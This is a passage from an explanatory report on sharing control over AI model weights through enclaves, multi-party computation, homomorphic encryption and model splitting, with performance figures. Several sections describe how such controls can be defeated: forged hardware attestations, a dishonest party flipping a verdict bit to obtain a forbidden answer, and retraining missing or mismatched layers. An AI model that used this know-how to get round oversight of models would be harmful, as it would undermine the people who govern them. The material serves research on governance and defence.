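| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several language models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
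| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training two models of over 40 billion parameters | 10–13% |

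Wang and colleagues give larger figures of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference by the lower, protected throughput. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues use the same base when they report that the unprotected GPU was 45 to 70 per cent faster. The table converts both sets of figures to losses relative to unprotected throughput. Users also waited longer in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the average time to complete a request rose by 21 per cent for Mistral and 27 per cent for Qwen.

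The GPU's calculations hardly slow down. Most of the lost speed comes from communication, as Asad and Grunseid showed by timing individual commands. Sending one command from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A common server program running the model Qwen3.5-9B sends about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. This almost exactly matches the measured increase per step, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also reduces the bandwidth of those links by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can only reduce this loss by sending less data across them. With short answers, MiniMax lost about 14 per cent of its speed on eight GPUs.

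Loading a model into a protected GPU is much slower. The same study measured 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 for an unprotected GPU. At those speeds, 140 gigabytes of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3, which helps to explain the poor result when models are constantly swapped. The delay would hardly matter for a service that loads a model once and runs it for days. Attestation need not slow the model's answers either. *EnclaveX* (2026) added its own attestation software to an enclave running Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 GPU and found no further slowdown.

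Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting small losses, though they also published losses of up to 39 per cent. Their figure of 1 to 3 per cent should probably be read as what careful engineers can achieve. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity, which is a safer assumption for a team that has not tuned its software.

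The training result matters because, if training took place in enclaves running agreed code, the developer would never need to have an unencrypted copy of the weights that it could secretly keep. A loss of 10 to 13 per cent might be acceptable for that, but the figure is for a single machine with eight GPUs. Frontier models train on many thousands of GPUs across many machines, and the study did not measure traffic between machines.

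### One signature behind every approval

All five key holders check signatures that trace back to the same chip manufacturers. Someone who can forge those signatures can pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave, and even a careful holder will then send it a key share. Splitting the key doesn't protect against this attack, because the same forgery works on all five holders.

In the earlier example, an intruder had a 0.86 per cent chance of collecting three of the five shares. Suppose there is also an independent 5 per cent chance that someone with the encrypted weights can forge an attestation. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9914, or 5.8 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the hardware, so adding more key holders would barely change the figure.

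The holders also have to trust a design they can only partly inspect. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source part of Nvidia's system is the driver component that runs in the operating system's core. The researchers had to work out the rest from scattered documents, experiments and, in places, informed guesses. Protection also depends on the settings. One mode for several GPUs leaves the links between them unencrypted and open to physical attack, as a reply confirms in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum.

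In September and October 2025, academic researchers published attacks that defeated attestation on several major platforms. WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail affected current Intel and AMD platforms, and SecurityWeek reports that it also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's enclave. The attacks required physical access to the server. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves. There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, according to The Hacker News (2025).

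The manufacturers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its product is not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type, and AMD gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Their position is defensible if the customer mainly fears hackers or other users of the same cloud. But under shared control, the enclave also has to restrain the cloud operator, which owns the building and employs the people who work there. A foreign government that leases a model and runs it in its own data centre would have all the time and privacy it needed to carry out such an attack.

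Some attacks do not require physical access. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud operator use software alone to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. Manufacturers can often correct such flaws with an update, whereas the weakness behind TEE.fail lasts as long as the hardware. Manufacturers sometimes also fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for one such flaw, which requires physical access. Once an update is available, key holders can refuse to release shares to any processor that lacks it.

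### Guards, second vendors and revocation

Large cloud companies have strong physical security, including armed guards and biometric checks. A physical attack in such a building would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. But a standard attestation identifies the processor, not its location. According to the essay, its author could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get an attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

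The operator can close this gap by signing a statement that it possesses a particular processor. Microsoft's cloud already provides something similar. Intel has published a standard format for such statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but its use is optional and the tools were not yet available when the essay appeared. The statement proves only that the operator claims to have the machine. If the operator is the party under suspicion, the evaluator or regulator would have to inspect the building or share control of its locks with the operator.

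Legal pressure could also get past the guards without anyone touching a server. The essay cites national security letters, which let the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. Whether one could force a chip manufacturer to hand over signing keys is speculation, as the essay acknowledges.

A second vendor can make forgery harder. For its service in Google's data centres, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that an attacker could use to extract user data. It also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. The original version ran entirely on Apple's hardware, and a critic quoted by Tsai (2024) objected that Apple could defeat the whole protection by adding a false processor to its own log. These measures partly answer that objection.

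The benefit depends on requiring both signatures for the same machine. If the holders accepted either an Intel or an AMD enclave, an attacker could choose the weaker one. The signatures must also be independent. TEE.fail showed that Nvidia's was not, because breaking the processor's enclave was enough to defeat it.

Revocation limits the damage only after somebody notices the theft, and it cannot bring back weights that an attacker has already copied. In Intel's scheme, a reset gives a processor a new identity, and attestations forged under the old one no longer match the operator's current statement. Holders can also refuse individual machines or whole product lines, but refusing everything vulnerable may not be practical. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected by TEE.fail. According to the essay, this includes every processor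 with TDX since the fourth generation. Holders who rejected them all could not use Intel's current enclaves.

Having more operators run a model would not make its weights safer. If five operators run the same model on the same question, a single honest one can expose a false answer, so each added operator makes the result more trustworthy. But each operator also has an enclave containing the complete weights, and a thief needs to break into only one. The essay therefore recommends using secure multi-party computation to divide the secret data itself when even one compromised location would be unacceptable, even though this makes the system slower.

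## Running a model on shares of its weights

An enclave hides a model's weights from the machine's operator, but the complete weights are still in one place, and every key holder depends on the same chip manufacturers. Secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another, avoids both weaknesses. If each party's input is a share of the weights, the parties can run the model without any of them ever holding the complete weights. They must cooperate on every word the model produces, whereas the holders of a split key cooperate only to load the model.

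### Adding and multiplying shares

The simplest shares are additive, meaning random numbers that add up to the secret. Suppose the developer and the evaluator from the earlier example share a weight, x = 3, and an input, y = 4, again modulo 17. The developer holds 11 and 6, and the evaluator holds 9 and 15. To add x and y, each party adds its own two numbers. The developer gets 0 and the evaluator gets 7, which are shares of the correct answer, 7. Neither has to send the other anything. Multiplying a shared value by a public number is just as easy.

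Multiplying two shared values is harder, because the product includes terms such as the developer's 11 times the evaluator's 15, which neither can calculate alone. The usual solution is a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. It uses up a "triple", which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c:

1. Before the computation, a dealer draws a = 2 and b = 5, calculates c = 10 and gives each party a share of all three.
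2. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. It sends both results to the other party.
3. Both parties add up the results. They have now "opened" two masked values, d = x − a = 1 and e = y − b = −1.
4. Each party calculates c + db + ea with its own shares of a, b and c. One of them also adds de.

The results are shares of the product, because xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de = 10 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 12.

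| Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum modulo 17 | Who sees the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | 9 | 3 | Nobody |
| y | 6 | 15 | 4 | Nobody |
| a | 14 | 5 | 2 | The dealer |
| b | 8 | 14 | 5 | The dealer |
| c | 3 | 7 | 10 | The dealer |
| d | 14 | 4 | 1 | Both parties |
| e | 15 | 1 | 16, or −1 | Both parties |
| xy | 13 | 16 | 12 | Nobody |

Both parties know that d = x − a = 1, but a could be any number, so x could be too. The dealer knows a but does not see d. If the dealer colluded with either party, the two could add a to d to recover x. The parties can avoid using a dealer by creating the triples themselves with a slower protocol. They must also use each mask for only one secret. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS* that two secrets with the same mask differ by exactly as much as their opened values do.

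### The cost of a transformer

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, a stack of similar layers. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. In a model with about 7 billion weights, the list typically has 4,096 entries, and each layer multiplies it by several matrices of weights.

Multiplying one token's list of values by a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes about 16.8 million multiplications. With a separate triple for each, the parties would have to open 33.6 million masked values. Masking the whole matrix at once requires far less communication. The dealer draws a random matrix A, and the parties open the difference between the weight matrix and A once, when they set up the model. For each token, the dealer then supplies a fresh random list and its product with A, both in shares. The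 parties open only the token's masked list of 4,096 values, about 33 kilobytes at eight bytes per value. They can keep using A because the weights do not change, so nobody sees a second masked version to compare with the first. This reduces only communication, since each party still does arithmetic on full-sized matrices.

Shares are whole numbers, so the parties scale up fractions. With a scale of 256, they store 1.5 as 384 and 2.25 as 576. The product, 221,184, includes the scale twice, so they must divide it by 256 to get 864, which stands for 3.375. Even this division needs a protocol, because no party knows the product.

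The other steps of a transformer layer are harder to compute on shares. Softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to one, which involves finding the largest score, calculating exponentials and dividing. Activation functions treat different ranges of numbers differently, so the parties must establish the range of a number they cannot see. Normalisation divides by a square root. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and found that these steps take most of the effort. Matrix multiplication takes most of the effort in ordinary inference (running a trained model), but under MPC it needs only one round, an exchange of messages in which each party waits for the others, while the other steps need many.

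Most of the difficulty comes from comparisons. The developer's share of x, 11, doesn't reveal whether x is below 5. The parties can convert x into shares of its binary digits and work through them, but this takes many rounds. Recent systems use function secret sharing instead. Suppose x = 3 has the mask 10, so the parties open 13. Checking whether x is below 5 then means checking whether the opened value is between 10 and 14. The dealer, who knows the mask, splits this check into two keys, neither of which reveals the range. Each party applies its key to 13 and gets one bit. The bits differ if x is below 5 and match otherwise. The comparison needs no further messages, but each pair of keys can be used only once, and a model makes an enormous number of comparisons.

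*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives figures for a small model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein:

| What is secret | Method of comparison | Comparisons | Rounds | Data sent by each server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, protein and weights | Binary digits | About 435,000 | 1,727 | 481 MB |
| Drug, protein and weights | Function secret sharing | About 435,000 | 90 | 41.5 MB |
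| Drug only | Binary digits | 12,624 | 1,549 | 13.2 MB |
| Drug only | Function secret sharing | 12,624 | 37 | 0.5 MB |

At 10 milliseconds per round, which is realistic between cities, the parties would spend 17 seconds waiting in the first case and 0.9 seconds in the second. Part of the saving in the last two rows comes from redesigning the model around a single secret input. That shortcut isn't available for shared control, which has to keep the weights secret.

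### Two, three or five parties

With two additive shares, both parties are needed to run the model or to steal its weights. Three-party systems are usually faster but rely on the stronger assumption that no two parties collude. In a common design, each secret is split into three parts, and each party holds a different two of them. Multiplying two secrets produces nine products of parts, and each product can be computed by at least one party, so the parties need no multiplication triples. But any two parties together hold all three parts. If the three were the developer, its cloud operator and the evaluator, the first two could reconstruct the weights and run the model without the evaluator, who could veto only runs that followed the official procedure.

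Additive shares extend to five parties, but all five must then be online for every token. If each is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, the model would be out of service 41 per cent of the time. Shamir's shares allow a lower threshold but complicate multiplication. Under a three-of-five rule, each secret lies on a parabola, and multiplying the shares of two secrets gives points on a curve of degree four. Five points are needed to determine such a curve, so all five holders would have to take part in each multiplication, even though three could recover the weights. Triples avoid this because any three holders can open d and e.

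Each additional party also adds work. When everyone sends masked values directly to everyone else, one opening takes two messages between two parties and 20 between five. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured computing time alone, with no network between the parties. Going from two parties to four raised it from 72 to 158 milliseconds for one small neural network and from 466 to 1,811 for another. Li, Hao and Chen (2026) write in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* that protocols based on Shamir's scheme require a lot of communication.

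### Parties that break the rules

Of the 62 systems in the review by Das and colleagues, 55 assume semi-honest parties, which may snoop but follow the protocol. Only four protect against malicious parties, and three are unclear. The semi-honest assumption is reasonable for a hospital and a technology company with a contract between them. It is much harder to justify for shared control, where the purpose is to restrain a party that may want to cheat. In a semi-honest protocol, the cloud operator could change the model's answer by adding a number to its share of an intermediate result, and the other parties would not notice.

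A standard defence gives every secret a tag, which is the secret multiplied by a random check number. The parties hold shares of the tag and the check number, and nobody knows the check number itself. If the check number is 7, the tag of x = 3 is 21, or 4 modulo 17. A party that secretly changes x from 3 to 4 must also raise the tag by 7, which it can only guess. Here the guess has a 1 in 17 chance of being right, but real systems use numbers so large that a guess almost never works.

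The tags require extra computation and communication, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) present *Mosformer*, a three-party system that protects the user's input and the weights against malicious parties. They report that, once the preparation is complete, it runs the small models BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, or faster. *SMASH*, which is more recent, describes a "performance collapse" in such systems on large models and presents a design meant to prevent it.

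Protocols that protect against malicious parties do not force them to cooperate. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) notes that a party can stop a computation by refusing to send data, though everyone's secrets stay safe. The paper describes this as a weakness, but it is the main attraction for shared control, because a regulator can stop the model by no longer sending messages.

### Measured speed

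*Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-party system from 2023 that produced one token from LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, in just under five minutes. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), it was the first system to handle a model of that size. The table compares it with later systems. BumbleBee runs between two parties without a dealer. SIGMA and FuseFSS use function secret sharing with a dealer, and their times exclude key preparation. A "pass" runs a whole text through the model once and produces one new token.

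| System | Parties | Model | Conditions | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three | LLaMA-7B | Local network, 20 gigabits a second | 164 s per token after the first | 2.1 GB sent |
| BumbleBee | Two | LLaMA-7B | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB sent |
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion weights | GPUs | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB sent, 255–419 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | Two and a dealer | GPT-2, 128 tokens | GPUs, public weights | 1.1 s per pass | 0.8 GB sent, 12 GB of keys |
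| FuseFSS | Two and a dealer | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | GPUs, public weights | 8.9 s per pass | 134 GB of keys |

The first three rows come from Das and colleagues, who warn against ranking systems by such figures. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems, they found only one whose results were directly comparable. Published figures can also differ for the same system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, compared with nearly 14 in the table.

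The fastest times are the least relevant to shared control, because Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default and protect only the user's input. Their method also works with weights in shares, but the matrix multiplications would then be slower. The times in the table also leave out the delays of a slow network. Ma and colleagues calculated that a 1.1-second pass through BERT would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer-distance one. Key holders could speed up the model by putting all their servers in one building, but that would expose the servers to the same guards, power supply and court orders.

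Accuracy is a smaller problem. Ma and colleagues compared their arithmetic with ordinary inference on 13 combinations of model and test, and no score differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 scored 60.9 per cent with their arithmetic and 60.6 per cent with ordinary inference.

Comparisons with ordinary inference on the same hardware are harder to find. Ma and colleagues came close when they ran BERT on one machine with BumbleBee and with ordinary inference. BumbleBee took 290 seconds and ordinary inference took 3.3, but BumbleBee ran on the machine's CPUs while ordinary inference ran on its GPU. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues put ordinary inference at tens of milliseconds per token and inference under MPC or homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 100,000 times as long. By comparison, the performance losses measured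 for enclaves were at most 41 per cent.

The largest conventional model that any system in the review had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Leading models have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues extrapolated from each system's published results to estimate the time and data needed for larger models. With 70 billion weights, PUMA would need about 27 minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. SIGMA would need only about two minutes per pass, but the dealer would first have to deliver 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take 20 minutes on a fast local network. With 405 billion weights, PUMA would need 2.6 hours per token. These models are five and 31 times larger than any the systems have run, and Das and colleagues claim only that their estimates have the right order of magnitude.

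Researchers are still finding large speedups. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* uses regularities in the unusually large values inside language models to make softmax more than five times faster and an activation function twice as fast. Some speedups, however, weaken the protection. *PermLLM* (2024) reached about three seconds per token with a 6-billion-weight model over a realistic network, partly by shuffling numbers instead of keeping them in shares during the difficult steps. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovered weights from systems defended by shuffling. A company that only wants to keep prompts confidential might accept that risk, but recovery of the weights would defeat the purpose of dividing them.

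MPC also uses more memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. With eight-byte shares, each party would need 560 gigabytes to hold its shares and enough GPUs to compute on them. A foundation or regulator would in effect have to run its own AI data centre to remain a key holder.

### Training on shares

Training a model under MPC would stop its developer from secretly keeping a complete copy, because the weights would exist only as shares from the first training step onward.

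Research on training a model this way is much less advanced. *Silenzio* (2025) covers secure outsourced training of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that lack most of a transformer's components. Training runs the same calculations as inference on a vast amount of text, then works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. Whenever the weights change, the parties need a new mask for each matrix, because opening the new weights under the old mask would reveal the adjustment.

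The 134 gigabytes of keys that Ma and colleagues needed for 64 tokens of LLaMA-7B inference come to 2.1 gigabytes per token. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, would use roughly two billion terabytes of keys for the forward calculations alone. Better protocols could greatly reduce this figure and still leave the training of a frontier model impractical.

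### Homomorphic encryption with a joint key

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The five parties could jointly create a key, each holding only a share of it, and use it to encrypt the weights. The cloud operator would then run the model on the encrypted weights alone, and the others would take part only at the end, by sending partial decryptions of the answer. The operator could run the model any number of times but could not read any answer without them. Since the parties exchange no messages during the calculation, slow connections between them would hardly matter.

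The holders can't tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted weight, so a dishonest operator could trick them into decrypting pieces of the model. To prevent this, they would need proof that each item they decrypt is an output of the agreed calculation.

Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, demonstrated joint decryption with three sites. He estimated how five genetic measurements affected survival in 235 lymphoma patients, treating the three disease subtypes as separate hospitals. In each round, a central program proposed values for the five effects. Each site calculated how well those values fitted its own patients and encrypted the resulting number. The program added the three encrypted numbers, and all three sites had to help decrypt the total. The final estimates matched those from unencrypted data to within two parts in a trillion.

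The program did far less than a language model would require. It only added encrypted numbers, while the sites did all the complicated mathematics on unencrypted data. All three "sites" were objects in one session on one computer, so no real boundary separated them. Narasimhan assumes honest-but-curious (semi-honest) parties and warns that a faulty partial decryption would corrupt the result without raising an error.

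Multiplication makes language models difficult to run on encrypted numbers. In the demonstration's scheme, the settings fix in advance how many multiplications can follow one another. The survival analysis needed a limit of one. A transformer needs far more and must repeatedly refresh its encrypted numbers, which is slow. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes on a GPU for a 128-token input to BERT, averaged over a batch of 256, so the whole batch takes about ten hours. For NEXUS, another such system, Das and colleagues report 52 seconds per token on a model with 7 to 13 billion weights when it handles 32 queries together, and about 28 minutes for a single query. The largest model in *ENSI* (2025) has 700 million weights, with accuracy close to that of ordinary inference.

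These designs mainly hide a user's input from a server that can read the weights. Shared control requires the weights to be encrypted too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes much longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. *MOAI* reports timings for both kinds of matrix multiplication, which suggest that each elementary product takes roughly 15 to 20 times as long when both numbers are encrypted. The comparison is loose because the matrices differ in shape.

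### Consent to an unseen use

Most of this research aims to let a customer such as a patient or a bank use a model without revealing their data to the provider or seeing the provider's weights. That aim allows one company to rent all the servers, as long as the servers do not pool the information they receive. Shared control, by contrast, requires separate organisations to run the servers, so that the model cannot complete a forward pass, the calculation that produces each token, unless every required party takes part. *From Models to Services* points out that all such methods depend on the provider agreeing to run the protocol. A regulator cannot impose such a protocol on a developer that still has its weights.

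South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, notes that privacy is sometimes in tension with auditability, the ability to trace how people have used a system. Suppose the evaluator helps to run the model but sees neither prompts nor answers. It can veto any token, but it can observe only who is asking, when, and how much text passes through. It could enforce a daily quota or cut off a customer, but it could not tell a request to repair a hospital's software from a request to attack it, because both would reach it as random numbers.

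The holders could insist on reading every prompt and answer. This would require no extra computation, since the weights can stay in shares while all the holders see the text. It would also make the first step easier, because each holder could look up its shares of a known token's embedding directly. But users would have to show their text to five organisations instead of one.

Alternatively, the parties can check the request against a policy inside the computation. They run a second, smaller model on shares of the prompt and the answer to classify the request. They reveal only its one-bit verdict and, if it is favourable, send the user their shares of the answer. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists "ethical LLM usage enforcement" among the applications of its cryptographic tools. Ma and colleagues suggest the less ambitious remedy of placing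 access controls, usage limits and audits at the authorised points where answers become readable.

Their timings give a rough estimate of how much time a check would add. If the classifier were the size of BERT, one check of 128 tokens would take 1.1 seconds and use 14 gigabytes of keys. Checking the prompt and the finished answer would take about 2.3 seconds, a small addition to the time for a full answer, since LLaMA-7B needs 8.9 seconds for every pass. Checking after every token would add about 13 per cent to the time of each pass. A classifier that had to recognise a disguised request for help with a weapon might need to be much larger, and one as large as LLaMA-7B would double the time of every pass it checked.

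The check also makes protection against malicious parties essential. In a two-party protocol, the verdict is a pair of bits that differ if the request is allowed and match if it is not. If the protocol assumes that both parties are semi-honest, a developer can get a forbidden answer by flipping its own bit before sending it. The evaluator would then see a favourable verdict and release its share of the answer.

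## Dividing the network between parties

Computing on shares is slow because all the parties take part in every multiplication. They could instead divide the model's layers among themselves, so that each holds some layers in readable form and runs them at normal speed. Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed this in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). They wanted every use of a model, and every step of its training, to require the consent of two or more parties, without the heavy computation that cryptography requires.

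### Activations forward, gradients back

Suppose the developer holds the first layers of a language model and the evaluator holds the rest. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The developer runs some training text through its layers.
2. It sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the evaluator.
3. The evaluator runs them through the remaining layers, measures the error in the prediction, and works backwards to adjust its own weights.
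4. It sends back gradients, numbers that describe how the error would change with each activation.
5. The developer uses the gradients to adjust its own weights.

Answering a question takes only the forward half of this procedure. Either party can stop the model by refusing to take part.

In a model with 7 billion weights, the developer would send 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The MPC system PUMA sent 2.1 gigabytes per token for a model of that size. Distance still causes some delay, about 50 milliseconds per token for a chain of five holders if each message takes 10 milliseconds. If the parties split the model before training starts, none of them ever has a complete copy to keep secretly.

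The holders also see more than they would under MPC. Whoever has the first layers can read the prompts, and whoever has the last layers can read the answers, so an evaluator that wants to watch for misuse should ask for one of those positions. But each holder fully controls its own layers, so the evaluator could retrain its part to change the model's behaviour, and the developer could detect this only from the results.

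If each of the five parties holds a different set of layers, all five must be online to run the model. They can instead allow any three to run it by cutting the model into ten parts and giving each part to a different group of three. Any three parties then hold every part, and any two lack exactly one. How well this protects against two colluding parties depends on how hard the missing part is to rebuild.

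### The cost of rebuilding missing layers

Fewer than the threshold number of key shares give no information about the key. Trained layers are different, because they learned to work together, and someone who has most of them can train replacements for the others. Martic and colleagues call this task model completion. They assume that the attacker has the training data and every weight except the missing ones, and they define the hardness of the task as a ratio:

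hardness = expected cost of retraining ÷ cost of the original training

The ratio is calculated using the fastest retraining method available, and both training runs are measured up to the same level of performance. A hardness of 0 would mean that recovery takes no training, and a hardness of 1 would mean that it takes as much as training from scratch.

To estimate it, Martic and colleagues trained five networks, replaced one layer or block in each with random numbers, and counted the training steps until the network recovered. AlexNet and ResNet50 learned to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other three networks learned by trial and reward, two on Atari video games and one in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. The table gives the range across layers, using the median amount of retraining needed with the best method tried for each. "Halfway" means halfway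 from an untrained network's performance to the original's best.

| Network | Task | Full recovery | Halfway recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | Atari | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, without recorded games | Atari | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| Rainbow, with recorded games | Atari | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | 39–51% | 28–62% |

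Full recovery from a missing layer required about 40 per cent as much training as the original network in many cases, and the layer's size hardly mattered. AlexNet's first layer has only 35,000 of the network's roughly 26 million weights, but replacing it took 39 per cent of the original training. Replacing a layer with nearly 17 million weights took 41 per cent. A foundation with few computers could therefore hold a small layer and still have a meaningful veto. It would have to choose the layer carefully, because replacing one small output layer of A3C took only 11 per cent.

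The game-playing networks were often harder to complete because a damaged player cannot gather useful experience. Rainbow needed much less training to recover when the attacker had recordings of the original network's games. Language models learn mostly from existing text, so an attacker would not face that obstacle in most of the training.

Partial recovery is a serious weakness because a thief may be content with a slightly worse model. ResNet50 recovered 90 per cent of its performance with 2 to 15 per cent of the training originally needed to reach that level. Martic and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 is easier to repair because it has skip connections. Skip connections, which transformers also have, add each block's output to its input instead of replacing the input.

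All these figures are upper bounds, as Martic and colleagues warn. They tried at most four retraining methods on any network, and faster ones probably exist. An attacker might also use recorded activations or slip its own examples into the training data. However, the researchers removed only one layer or block at a time, and a party that lacked half the network would presumably need more retraining.

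### Making stolen pieces incompatible

In a long-running network, an intruder could also copy every piece by breaking into one holder after another. In an open network, a participant could do the same by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, similar to refreshing key shares, in which the holders keep changing their pieces so that copies from different times don't fit together.

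At one boundary, the first holder's last step multiplies its data by a matrix V, and the second holder's first step multiplies the result by a matrix U. Together they turn x into xVU. To change the pieces:

1. The first holder draws a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the second.
2. The first holder replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U.
3. Both delete T.

Suppose the first holder applies a weight matrix U and the second applies V to the result. Replacing U with T⁻¹U and V with VT, for any invertible matrix T, leaves the output unchanged because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. For example, suppose the first holder would send the pair (3, 1), and the second multiplies the two numbers by 2 and 5 and adds the results to get 11. If T is a clockwise quarter turn, the pair becomes (−1, 3) and the second holder's weights become (−5, 2), which still gives 11.

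| First holder's numbers | Second holder's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old: (3, 1) | Old: (2, 5) | 11 |
| New: (−1, 3) | New: (−5, 2) | 11 |
| Old: (3, 1) | New: (−5, 2) | −13 |
| New: (−1, 3) | Old: (2, 5) | 13 |

The holders repeat this at every boundary. A thief who copied the first piece after the third change and the second piece after the sixth would need the product of the fourth, fifth and sixth matrices to fit them together, but would know only the sixth. Pieces copied one change apart can still be matched, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they join. Skip connections make each transformer piece depend on the matrices at both of its boundaries, so the thief needs to copy every piece within three consecutive steps.

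Formulas derived by Long and colleagues show how much this helps. Suppose a model has ten pieces with five copies of each, and every 30 seconds the network changes the matrices and randomly reassigns machines to pieces. An attacker with 1 per cent of the machines would almost certainly collect all ten pieces within two hours if the matrices never changed, but has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of succeeding in a whole year if they do. An attacker with 5 per cent of the machines would probably succeed within a day even with the changes. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker controls at most 1 per cent of the machines, and they propose keeping each machine on the same piece so that an attacker cannot keep getting new pieces.

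The method has little effect on performance. On the language models Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 changes left the predictions practically the same. At lower numerical precision, rounding errors eventually ruined the model unless the holders kept high-precision copies of their weights on disk. Changing the Llama model's matrices every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to response time, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to GPU memory.

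The changes added 1.6 per cent to training time and less than 1 per cent to memory use. Three sizes of GPT-2 finished training with error scores within 0.01 of normal. The holders cannot use Adam, a common training algorithm, because it stores squared gradients. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, which are needed to convert the stored values to match the new matrices. Long and colleagues used the Muon algorithm instead. They ran everything on single machines, so the effects of using a real computer network are unknown.

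If the same text passes through the model at two different times, the activations differ only by the missing matrix product, and a thief who sees both sets can solve for it. Long and colleagues argue that identical inputs would be rare and that comparing the piece with other copies of it would expose anyone who faked them.

The second attack joined incompatible layers of Llama-3.2-1B and retrained the whole model. Before retraining, the joined model performed no better than a random one. Retraining it to predict text as well as the original took about 60 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch, and reaching a somewhat higher standard took about 80 per cent.

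This evidence is about transformers, but it comes from the method's inventors, who work at Pluralis Research, a company that builds such networks. The problem also differs from the one Martic and colleagues studied, because the attacker had every layer but the layers did not fit together. Other attacks may need less computation. The attacker could freeze the stolen layers and learn only the missing matrices, which have about 4 million numbers per boundary in a model with over a billion weights. If the matrices are pure rotations, as in the main tests, the attacker might also be able to align the statistics of activations recorded at different times, without needing identical inputs. Long and colleagues do not report testing either attack.

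The defence assumes that most participants are honest and that no group controls many machines. These assumptions suit a large pool of strangers better than five organisations. If four of the five holders collude, they can copy their pieces at the same moment, and those pieces will work together. They then lack only the fifth holder's layers, and the changing matrices do not make those layers harder to retrain.

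### Training runs among separate participants

Several groups have trained models on machines across the internet, most of them without dividing the model. For Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, each participant had a complete copy of the model. Each trained its copy alone for 30 steps, then uploaded a summary of how the weights had changed, compressed by a factor of more than 146. All participants then averaged the selected summaries and started the next round from the same weights. Anyone with the necessary hardware could take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as the largest of this kind.

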